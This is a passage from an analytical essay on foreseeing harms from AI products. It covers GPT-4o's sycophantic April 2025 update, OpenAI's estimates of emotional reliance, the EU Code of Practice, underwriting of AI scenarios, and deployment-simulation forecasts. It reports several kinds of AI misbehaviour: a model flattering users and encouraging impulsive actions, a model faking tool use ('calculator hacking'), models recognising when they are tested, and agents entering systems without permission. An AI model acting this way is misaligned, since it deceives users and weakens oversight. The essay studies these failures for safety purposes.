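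The trial was also too small to reveal much about the most attached users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment, and at that rate a random sample of 981 would include one or two such users.

The study gave the safety researchers the modest idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of their colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the company took up the idea only months later. The evidence was weak, as the critics said, but an unnecessary break reminder does little harm, so weak evidence could have been enough to justify one.

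### The April 2025 update

The researchers published their results in March 2025. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Such emails are hard to recognise as warnings because they read like praise.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and finished the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explains how that happened.

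In this kind of training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score highly. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in check. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

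OpenAI had checked the update in four main ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Experts trying the model | Whether it felt helpful and respectful | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
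| A/B test (comparing versions on a small share of users) | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The company's research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process either. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few experts' unease against good test scores and users who liked the update, and chose to release it.

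Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's experts identified the update's sycophancy before release. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag it and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But according to The Decoder, a technology news site that summarised the New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Managers reportedly approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often.

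OpenAI saw that something was wrong within about two days of releasing the update. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman called the updated model "too sycophantic and annoying". Anyone can notice flattery in a single conversation, but two days of monitoring would be much less likely to reveal that people were slowly becoming dependent.

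### From 0.15% to a million people

OpenAI gave its first public estimate of the size of the problem in October 2025, more than a year after the system card. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimates that in a given week:

- 0.15% of users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT;
- 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent;
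- 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI didn't give the number of users, but it can be estimated from TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). If 0.15% of weekly users is more than a million people, ChatGPT had at least 670 million weekly users. More than a million people a week therefore showed heightened attachment, and at least 470,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the April update, so the same rate of attachment would have meant 750,000 people.

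The Decoder puts the number of vulnerable users at about three million a week. It probably added all three groups together, since their combined 0.37% of 800 million users is 2.96 million. But the groups overlap, so the sum counts some people more than once.

Even the figure of a million is uncertain, because software that looks for something rare will produce many false alarms. Suppose it flags everyone who is unusually attached, but also one in 1,000 other users. Then about two-thirds of the 0.15% of users flagged would be false alarms, and the true number would be closer to 350,000. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change considerably.

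The estimate also covers only one week. Over a year, the number of people affected would be about a million if the same people are attached every week, and much higher if they change from week to week. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them would have been just as isolated without ChatGPT.

Comparing two versions would be more useful for a release decision than the total. If an update raised the share of attached users from 0.15% to 0.18%, an A/B test with about 290,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase (at 5% significance). The two groups together would make up only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025. The invented companion app discussed earlier would have needed a far larger trial, but OpenAI can look for signs of attachment in the conversations themselves. The test would have to run long enough for attachment to form, which might take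 months.

### Retirement, lawsuits and new tests

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes GPT-5 as less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding unhealthy reliance. Many users missed the older model's friendliness, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI responded in October with a warmer tone and a choice of personalities. The company was also aiming to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite protests from users who had become attached to it.

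By then OpenAI was facing lawsuits, and more have followed. On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued the company, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when, the states allege, they were harmful. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had brought a similar case in June. Private plaintiffs have sued too, among them a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). These claims are allegations, and in December 2026 families suing in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

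After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. The new test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* checks whether a model's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. Mental health experts also found 42% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about reliance.

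These tests would probably catch another update like the one in April, but they examine what the model writes, not how using it affects people. A chatbot could encourage every user to phone a friend and still be so pleasant and useful that fewer of them do. OpenAI would have to follow users over time to detect that, as it did with MIT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes a later safeguard that looks for risks that build up over many messages, but it covers self-harm and harm to others, not reliance.

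### A training fault and a product people liked

The April flattery was mainly a fault. OpenAI did not intend the model to behave that way, and restoring the earlier version removed the worst of it. The programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's account of this "AI personality bug" to a good report on a service outage (Willison (2025)).

If OpenAI used flattery to keep people coming back, as the states allege, then the product was doing what OpenAI wanted, and the resulting dependence would instead be a success-driven harm.

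On either account, emotional reliance is closer to a harm caused by the product's success. Heavy users were already more dependent than others in autumn 2024, months before the faulty update. Signs of attachment were still common in October 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update and replaced the default model. People used ChatGPT heavily at least partly because they liked it. But the effects of the product's appeal and the model's sycophancy can't be fully separated, because earlier versions of GPT-4o were somewhat sycophantic too. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 0.15% would remain if the model never gave a reply that broke the company's rules.

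OpenAI's reliance on user approval also helped cause the fault and then hide it. The company used thumbs-up ratings to train the model, then used similar ratings to judge it in the A/B test. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not it is good for people. Only the experts who tried the model noticed anything wrong, and theirs was the only check that didn't depend on a score.

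### Imagining, estimating and deciding

OpenAI imagined the harm reasonably well. It described emotional reliance in 2024, and its staff had discussed sycophancy before the update. OpenAI wrongly expected voice to be the main danger, but a team worried about attachment could have corrected that mistake through research.

OpenAI was slower to estimate the size of the harm. The system card contains no estimate, the study with MIT was too small to count the most attached users, and the first public estimate came after hundreds of millions of people were using the product. OpenAI had the conversations and software to make a rough estimate much sooner, since Phang and colleagues had already scanned millions of conversations for emotional cues.

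OpenAI's most serious failure was that these concerns had too little effect on its decisions. Its release tests did not measure emotional reliance, it took months to introduce break reminders, and it gave the experts' doubts less weight than the A/B results. In each case somebody at the company had noticed a possible problem, but no rule required anyone to act on it.

An ordinary premortem therefore probably would not have prevented the April release. Premortems are good at bringing out worries that people have kept to themselves, but OpenAI's experts had already voiced theirs. A team told that the update had "failed" might also have thought first of users disliking it, but the A/B test showed that users liked it.

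A harmful-success prompt would have had a better chance of revealing the problem. The team could have imagined that users rated the new version highly and came back more often, but were worse off. One obvious explanation is that the model told them what they wanted to hear. The leader could then have asked what the A/B test would show in that case. It would have looked like a success, so the team would have known before the results arrived that good ratings couldn't rule out sycophancy. That might have persuaded the team to test for it first.

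Even so, the exercise would have helped only if OpenAI had acted on the results. The company already knew that sycophancy was a risk and hadn't written a test for it, so the exercise could have identified the same risk again without leading to a test.

### Judging the release after the fact

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, can lead readers to judge OpenAI too harshly here. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that "looking back", its testers had been hinting at something important. Before the release, their remark that the model felt slightly off may have sounded like many remarks about other updates.

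Whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers depends on how often they felt uneasy about harmless updates. Suppose that one update in ten is harmful and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the harmful ones. If they also feel uneasy about 20% of the harmless ones, an update that makes them uneasy has a 31% chance of being harmful. If they feel uneasy about 60% of the harmless ones, the chance is only 13%. The earlier threshold for delaying a release was a 20% chance of harm, assuming the harm is five times as bad as the delay. By that threshold, OpenAI should have waited in the first case and released the update in the second.

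OpenAI hasn't published these rates. But it could have delayed the update for a few days, rather than abandoning it, to test for whatever was bothering the experts. Even at 13%, that would have been worthwhile if the harm were at least eight times as bad as the delay. The decision to release therefore looks like a mistake, even with some allowance for hindsight.

The system card needs the same caution, because a reader who knows what happened will go straight to the paragraphs on attachment. In the same section, OpenAI suggested that people might get used to interrupting the model and carry the habit into human conversation, which few would cite as foresight. To judge how well OpenAI predicts harm, someone would have to check all the harms it has imagined in its system cards, including those that never happened, and look for serious ones it left out.

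## Linking imagined harms to release decisions: the EU Code of Practice, underwriting and deployment simulation

When OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, no rule made the release depend on its staff's worries. The EU has since introduced such a rule for the most advanced AI models through its code of practice. Developers that sign the code promise to write scenarios of what could go wrong and to release a model only if they find the risks acceptable.

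The code does not specify how to turn a scenario into an estimate that can guide a decision. One proposal is for insurance specialists to price each scenario. OpenAI has tried forecasting a new model's behaviour by replaying old conversations.

### The duty to write scenarios

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

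Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer has to complete five steps before putting such a model on the market:

1. It identifies the risks, partly by "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic".
2. For each identified risk, it must "develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios". The glossary defines one as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise".
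3. It analyses each risk, building on the scenarios, and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set and justified in advance, with a safety margin.
5. It proceeds only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

The last step is a release gate, a condition the developer must meet before releasing a product. If the risks aren't acceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, repeat the assessment, and hold back or restrict the model if necessary.

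The developer has a lot of freedom within these steps. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate", and an estimate can be as rough as "moderate". The chapter suggests gathering information through expert panels, trend forecasts and surveys of affected people, but it doesn't prescribe a premortem or any other method for writing scenarios. A developer could therefore write one short scenario per risk without mentioning mass adoption.

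### How far the duty reaches success-driven harms

Every signatory has to consider four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps to cause attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
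- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The first and third mostly involve misuse, and the second involves a model that doesn't do what people intend. Manipulation comes closest to a harm caused by a product's success, but its definition refers to "strategic distortion", so a chatbot that people simply enjoy too much probably wouldn't qualify.

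Signatories must also look for other risks, drawing on examples that include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. The chapter treats a risk that grows with a model's reach as more likely to be systemic, and lists the number of users as a possible source of risk. Under one of its introductory principles, developers should extrapolate from current adoption rates when they identify risks. A developer that took these provisions seriously would have to imagine its product succeeding.

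However, a systemic risk must also be "specific to high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This could exclude many success-driven harms. A developer could argue that emotional reliance doesn't depend on the latest capabilities, since some users stayed attached to GPT-4o after OpenAI released newer models. A regulator could reply that a model with much better memory and a more convincing voice would create stronger attachment than older models could. Both readings seem defensible, and the developer is the first to decide which one applies.

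The AI tool that writes job applications is an easier case. Models far from the most advanced can write a good cover letter, so it would be hard to call the resulting flood of applications specific to high-impact capabilities. The chapter also applies to developers of models, not to companies that build products on someone else's model, so the company behind the tool would have no duty under it to write any scenario.

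Even when a success-driven harm counts as systemic, the usual acceptance criteria fit it poorly. Signatories normally define risk levels by what a model can do, such as how much it would help someone build a weapon. The harm from infinite scroll depended on how many people used it and for how long, while its capabilities never changed. The chapter allows other criteria for risks outside the four specified ones if capability levels are unsuitable. A developer could use this exception to set a limit on the share of users who show signs of dependence.

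### Signatories, frameworks and enforcement

In September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Meta had announced that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they have to show this in some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

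Each signatory must adopt a framework describing how it manages systemic risk. The framework must include risk levels and a general description of the company's process, but it need not include the scenarios themselves. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders may therefore learn that a company writes scenarios but be unable to check whether any involve mass adoption.

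OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how such a document can exclude slow harms. The version adopted in April 2025, shortly before the EU published its code, dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. A tracked risk had to meet several conditions, including that people would feel its severe harms immediately or have no feasible way to remedy them. A gradual loss of friendships would probably not meet that condition, however many people it affected.

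The rules for new models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

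On August 24, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 developers and concerned safety and copyright (TIC's en la Web, 2026, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*). In September, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

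The September warning followed incidents in which AI agents had entered systems they had no right to enter. Such faults understandably came first, but it isn't clear that the AI Office could do much about slower harms. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier and think about what they meant, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October 2026.

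### Separating storytellers from underwriters

The code allows the same team to write the scenarios and then estimate how likely they are. But vivid stories can inflate probability estimates, as Tetlock's experiments with political experts showed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the two jobs to different people.

In their procedure, an agency such as an insurer, a charity or a government body writes a detailed story of a catastrophe involving AI. It sends the story to a group of underwriters, the specialists who decide what insurers should charge for a risk. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines their answers with estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the result for decision-makers, and starts again with a new story.

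Something similar already exists for terrorism. In one exercise, the US government had insurers imagine that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and that the wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres northeast. The insurers then estimated their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical costs. They didn't have to estimate the probability of the attack. Estimating probability is the harder part of what Carpenter and colleagues propose.

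The proposal divides catastrophes into three groups: those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Each new story moves an event from the third group to the second. Analysts who rely only on past events ignore the second group and may assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

The value of a story in this system depends on a simple formula:

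expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event

Suppose the underwriters expect an event that costs €2 billion to happen once every 50 years. The expected loss is 0.02 × €2 billion, or €40 million a year. If similar events that have already happened cost €10 million a year, the total is €50 million. An analyst who looks only at the past would report €10 million, and one who informally adds a quarter of the imagined risk would report €20 million. If the imagined losses overlap with the past ones, the total will count some losses twice.

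Carpenter and colleagues argue that separating the underwriters from the people who write the scenarios lets the underwriters read a frightening story sceptically and decide that it will almost never happen. This is sensible, because someone who has spent a month making a story believable is poorly placed to judge it.

Separation may not be enough, though. In the freight workshops, experts tended to favour the investments that suited their scenario, even though other people had written it. Underwriters could be affected in the same way. They usually price risks using past claims, which don't exist for a catastrophe that has never happened.

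A bad estimate can be worse than none. If the true frequency is once in 50 years but the story leads the underwriters to estimate once in 10, they will report an expected loss of €200 million instead of €40 million. That is €160 million too high, whereas ignoring the story would have given a figure €40 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues discuss this danger, and their case for separating the underwriters from the storytellers assumes that the underwriters are calmer.

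The paper contains a mathematical model but no trial. The model can't show that the procedure makes estimates more accurate, because it measures the errors of people who don't speculate against the estimates of people who do. It also assumes that the underwriters' errors about the size of losses average zero. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to find out whether the procedure is useless is to try it. An insurer could do that fairly cheaply by having one group write stories, giving the same stories to a second group, and comparing the frequencies the two groups estimate.

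### The traffic jam that the model leaves out

*Dark Speculation* opens with a remark by the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not just the automobile. The remark applies well to foreseeing harms that come from a product's success, but the paper's model would miss most of those harms.

The model splits losses into gradual changes and sudden jumps, and the procedure updates only the jumps. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave out gradual losses to concentrate on catastrophes, but many success-driven harms are gradual. If each of the 5,000 cases a month in the companion-app example cost €1,000 in treatment and lost work, the total would be €60 million a year. That is more than the €40 million from the imagined catastrophe, but the estimate would omit it because there is no single event to write a story about.

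Underwriters could still price such a harm by multiplying the number of cases by the cost of each. They would need someone to suggest the harm and estimate its rate, and a company could also keep those two jobs separate. Aggregate harms would be harder to price, because underwriters would need a separate estimate for each level of adoption, such as 10%, 50% and 90% of job applicants.

### Replaying old conversations

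A developer that already has millions of users can estimate some rates before a release instead of imagining them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
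3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another model count the known kinds. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The replayed messages come from real users, so they give the new model few signs that it is being tested. When OpenAI had a model classify conversations as tests or real use, the model labelled at least 98.9% of the examples from each group of traditional tests as tests. It gave that label to only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

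Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. In 13 cases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7.

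Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4, the latest of the four models, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with 0.87 for assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

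Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this "no change" forecast, but they found no support for that overall. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories. They point out that these included 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But a "no change" forecast is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows which ones they are until after the release.

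The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the test environment and the live product, which OpenAI could fix. Williams and colleagues calculate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

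The team also made some of its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. It registered a first set in March 2026, improved the method after the release, and then registered new forecasts before looking at the results, to guard against fitting them to the outcome. A release committee, however, would have had only the first set.

### The forecast for emotional reliance

One of the 20 categories covers replies that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in a user's relationship with the chatbot. The previous model produced 12.6 such replies per 100,000. The simulation predicted a rate of 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 32.1. Per billion replies, that means 321,000 such replies instead of the predicted 106,000.

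The error may have come from the test environment, as other errors did, or people may have talked to the new model differently, which old conversations couldn't have shown. Either way, the forecast would have falsely reassured a release committee.

The comparison was still worth making, because OpenAI now knows how far off this forecast was. The EU code requires a safety margin that takes account of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and records like this could show that accuracy. Suppose a developer would accept no more than 30 such replies per 100,000. A forecast of 10.6 would pass. But if the developer knew that a similar forecast had once been three times too low, it could multiply the new one by three, giving 31.8, which is over the limit. Applying the 21-fold error to every category would block almost any release, so the developer would need enough past forecasts to set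 a reasonable margin for each category.

Regulators and other developers could use the method, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but they still identified the better of two models 64% of the time. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on real use could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

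### What each method can detect

The table compares the three methods on one proportional and one aggregate harm from the AI tutor example.

| Method | Students get less practice | Schools cut human tutors | Link to the release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Covered only if the developer considers it systemic | Covered only if the developer considers it systemic | The developer may release only if it finds the risks acceptable |
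| Dark speculation | Left out because it is gradual | Included only if it happens as a sudden event | Decision-makers receive an estimate of losses |
| Deployment simulation | Can count replies that give away the answer | Can't detect it | Decision-makers receive forecast rates |

Deployment simulation is the only one of the three methods with a record of checked forecasts, but it measures the narrowest set of harms. OpenAI's categories all describe misbehaviour, so the method currently counts only faults and cases where the model assists misuse. A developer could add a category for behaviour that breaks no rule, such as giving a student the full solution on request. If the new model did this in 40% of tutoring conversations and the old one in 25%, the developer would have good reason to expect students to practise less, but would still need a trial with students to measure how much they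 learned.

Somebody has to think of that category first, and the search for new misbehaviour in step 4 might not flag a correct and friendly solution as a problem. A harmful-success prompt could help, because the developer can work out what to count from a story in which students stop working through hard problems themselves.

A simulation can also miss rare harms. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including one. The sample also leaves out business customers, temporary chats and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It covers only OpenAI's "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, and people looking for companionship may prefer a faster model.

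Replaying more conversations wouldn't reveal aggregate harms, for the more basic reason that these harms occur outside the conversations. A million replayed conversations with the job-application tool could show that every letter is accurate and well written, but not that employers have stopped reading letters.

Deployment simulation also misses changes in users' habits, because each replay ends after a single reply. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. But they were forecasting how often the model misbehaves, and the models were similar enough that people probably used them in similar ways. They warn against assuming the method would work as well after a large change in what a model can do.

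A developer replaying last year's tutoring conversations would see questions from students who could still ask a teacher or a human tutor for help. If schools later cut their tutors, students would bring the AI different questions, perhaps late at night and with nobody else to ask. Those conversations don't exist yet, so the developer would have to imagine them.

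## How a lab could run the exercise before a release

A lab can use deployment simulation to count a behaviour only after somebody has thought to look for it, and the EU code leaves developers to work out how to identify the behaviours to look for. A lab could do this in seven steps, using the best-supported parts of premortems, scenario exercises and forecasting research, though nobody seems to have tried all seven together.

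In the table, "tested" means at least one controlled experiment found a benefit, though none of those experiments had people try to foresee harms caused by a product's success. "Inferred" means research on a related question suggests a benefit.

| Step | What people do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write alone | Each person answers a failure prompt and a harmful-success prompt | Failure prompt and writing alone tested; harmful-success prompt untested |
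| 2. Ask outsiders | People who would deal with the product's users answer the same prompts | Inferred |
| 3. Merge | An editor combines harms that overlap | Inferred |
| 4. Estimate | A separate group gives probabilities, starting from base rates (how often similar harms have happened) | Base rates and averaging tested; separate group untested |
| 5. Watch | The company chooses a measurable warning sign and an owner for each harm | Untested |
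| 6. Decide | The company applies a release gate that it set in advance | Untested |
| 7. Score | A year later, the company compares the forecasts with what happened | Inferred |

Once a lab has a good list of possible harms, it should also watch for them and decide what to do about them. There is no direct evidence that these two steps work, but they were what OpenAI most lacked with GPT-4o.

### Writing the list

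OpenAI and Meta launched personal AI agents in 2026, and some of the effects on other people are already visible. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Meta's agent, Muse, can read a user's email, book tables and make purchases with the user's permission, according to Faisal's *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (2026). Suppose a third company is about to release a similar agent, first to 50,000 people in a pilot and eventually to 10 million.

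A dozen employees start by writing alone for ten minutes on each prompt. The failure prompt is "It is a year from now, and the agent has failed. Why?" They might answer that the agent booked the wrong flights, or that people wouldn't trust it with a credit card.

The harmful-success prompt is longer: "It is a year from now, and tens of millions of people use the agent every day. It does what they ask, and they mean no harm. People are worse off because of it. How did that happen?" Possible answers include:

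- Approving a good offer takes one tap, so some users approve more than they can afford.
- Agents send so many polite messages that people stop reading anything from strangers.
- Every customer claims every refund the rules allow, so shops change the rules.

The answer about refunds comes from asking what happens when everybody adopts an advertised use. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, one example is an agent that notices that a recently bought TV is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. One customer who does this gains $300. But a shop can afford such a policy partly because few people check prices after buying, so if agents check for everyone, the shop may end the policy or raise its prices. A team could ask the same question about each line of its own marketing page.

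McDermott says a premortem can take less than 30 minutes, so a team could fit both prompts into an hour. Farnam Street recommends splitting the participants, with one group explaining a disaster and the other a success. With only a dozen people, it seems better for everyone to answer both prompts, because otherwise the two employees who understand payments might be in the same group. Half could start with the disaster and half with the success, in case the first prompt influences answers to the second.

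### Asking the people on the other end

An agent messages and phones people who never chose to use it, so the company should invite some of them to the exercise. For this product, they might be a restaurant owner, a customer service manager and a journalist with a public email address.

Outsiders did foresee some of this. In October 2026, Muir predicted in *AI is going to become very, very annoying* that life would become extremely irritating for many people once everyone had agents working for them. In mid-November, after Meta announced that Muse could phone US businesses for paying subscribers, Loosemore (2026) warned in *AI Agents Hit The Phones* that such agents could vastly increase the demand on telephone services. Two weeks later, Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reported that British restaurants were struggling with automated reservation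 requests. One owner described arguing with a caller that sounded human and, when asked, said it was an AI.

Loosemore thought services probably had a few years before such agents became mainstream. That may still be right, but some restaurants had trouble much earlier. Outsiders may be better at predicting what harm will occur than when, and anyone who searches for warnings afterwards will tend to find the ones that turned out to be right.

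A company that does not want to reveal an unreleased product can describe it only as "an assistant that phones and emails on its user's behalf", which is all a restaurant owner needs to know.

### From answers to probabilities

The employees and outsiders might produce 60 answers, many of them overlapping. "Agents email strangers to find customers", "spam filters stop working" and "people miss real enquiries" are stages of one harm, and counting them separately would inflate its probability. The editor should write the harm as one statement that somebody could later check, such as "Within a year of release, people who publish an email address for work miss at least one in ten genuine enquiries because of messages from agents." The editor can list the original answers underneath as possible causes, since each may suggest a different remedy.

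Five other people then estimate the probability of each one-sentence statement without seeing the stories. Each person answers alone, and the company averages the results.

If 9 of the 120 harms on the company's earlier lists came true, the group's starting estimate would be 7.5%. The group could also start from earlier tools that made it cheap to contact strangers, such as bulk email and automatic diallers. Both led to floods of unwanted messages or calls, which suggests a much higher estimate. The choice of comparison can matter more than any later adjustment, and there is no formula for making it, so the group should at least record both starting points and explain which it relied on.

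Friedman found that officials tended to believe whichever statement they saw, so the lab could also ask some of the group to estimate the chance that the harm will happen and the others to estimate the chance that it won't. If the averages are 30% for the harm and 80% for no harm, the second implies a 20% chance of harm, and the lab can use the midpoint, 25%.

### Warning signs and a gate

For each serious harm, the company picks something it can measure and a person with the power to respond. If the harm is that some users approve more purchases than they can afford, the company could look for overdue bills soon after a burst of buying. The agent reads the user's email, so the company could count these cases automatically if users agree. The person responsible might be the head of payments, with authority to lower the spending limit without asking a committee.

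The company also has to set its limit for harm before the pilot starts, or it will be tempted to choose one that the results already meet. For example, it could decide to expand the release only if no more than 2 in 10,000 users a month fall behind on a bill because of the agent.

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a pilot with 50,000 users will produce about 5 cases a month:

50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5

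At 10 million users, the same rate means 1,000 cases a month:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000

Five cases are half the limit, but they don't show that the true rate is below it. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.3 per 10,000 (the 95% confidence interval), or roughly 320 to 2,300 cases a month among 10 million users. If the company wants the whole interval to be below its limit, the pilot can have at most three cases. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would meet that condition only about a quarter of the time.

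With 200,000 users, the same agent would pass about 95% of the time. The larger pilot is much less likely to reject a product that deserves to pass, but it harms about 20 people a month instead of 5.

As with the companion app, the company would also have to tell these cases apart from those of people who would have fallen behind anyway. Here it could check what each person had bought through the agent beforehand.

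### What a staged release can and cannot reveal

In a staged release, a company offers its product to progressively larger groups and can stop between stages. OpenAI first offered its Dots agents only to subscribers on its Pro plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that this was because the agents need a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. On December 2, about nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan.

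Nine weeks is long enough to count people who overspend in their first month, but too short to show what happens to someone who hasn't compared prices or written a difficult email for two years. The first users may also differ from later ones. People who can afford an expensive subscription are probably less likely to miss a bill, so an agent might pass a spending gate at the first stage and fail it at the second. The company should repeat the count each time it releases the agent to more people.

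The flooded inbox is harder to detect. Suppose each agent sends three messages a day to strangers, and all these messages go to the 5 million people who publish a work address. Suppose also that each recipient can read 20 such messages a day.

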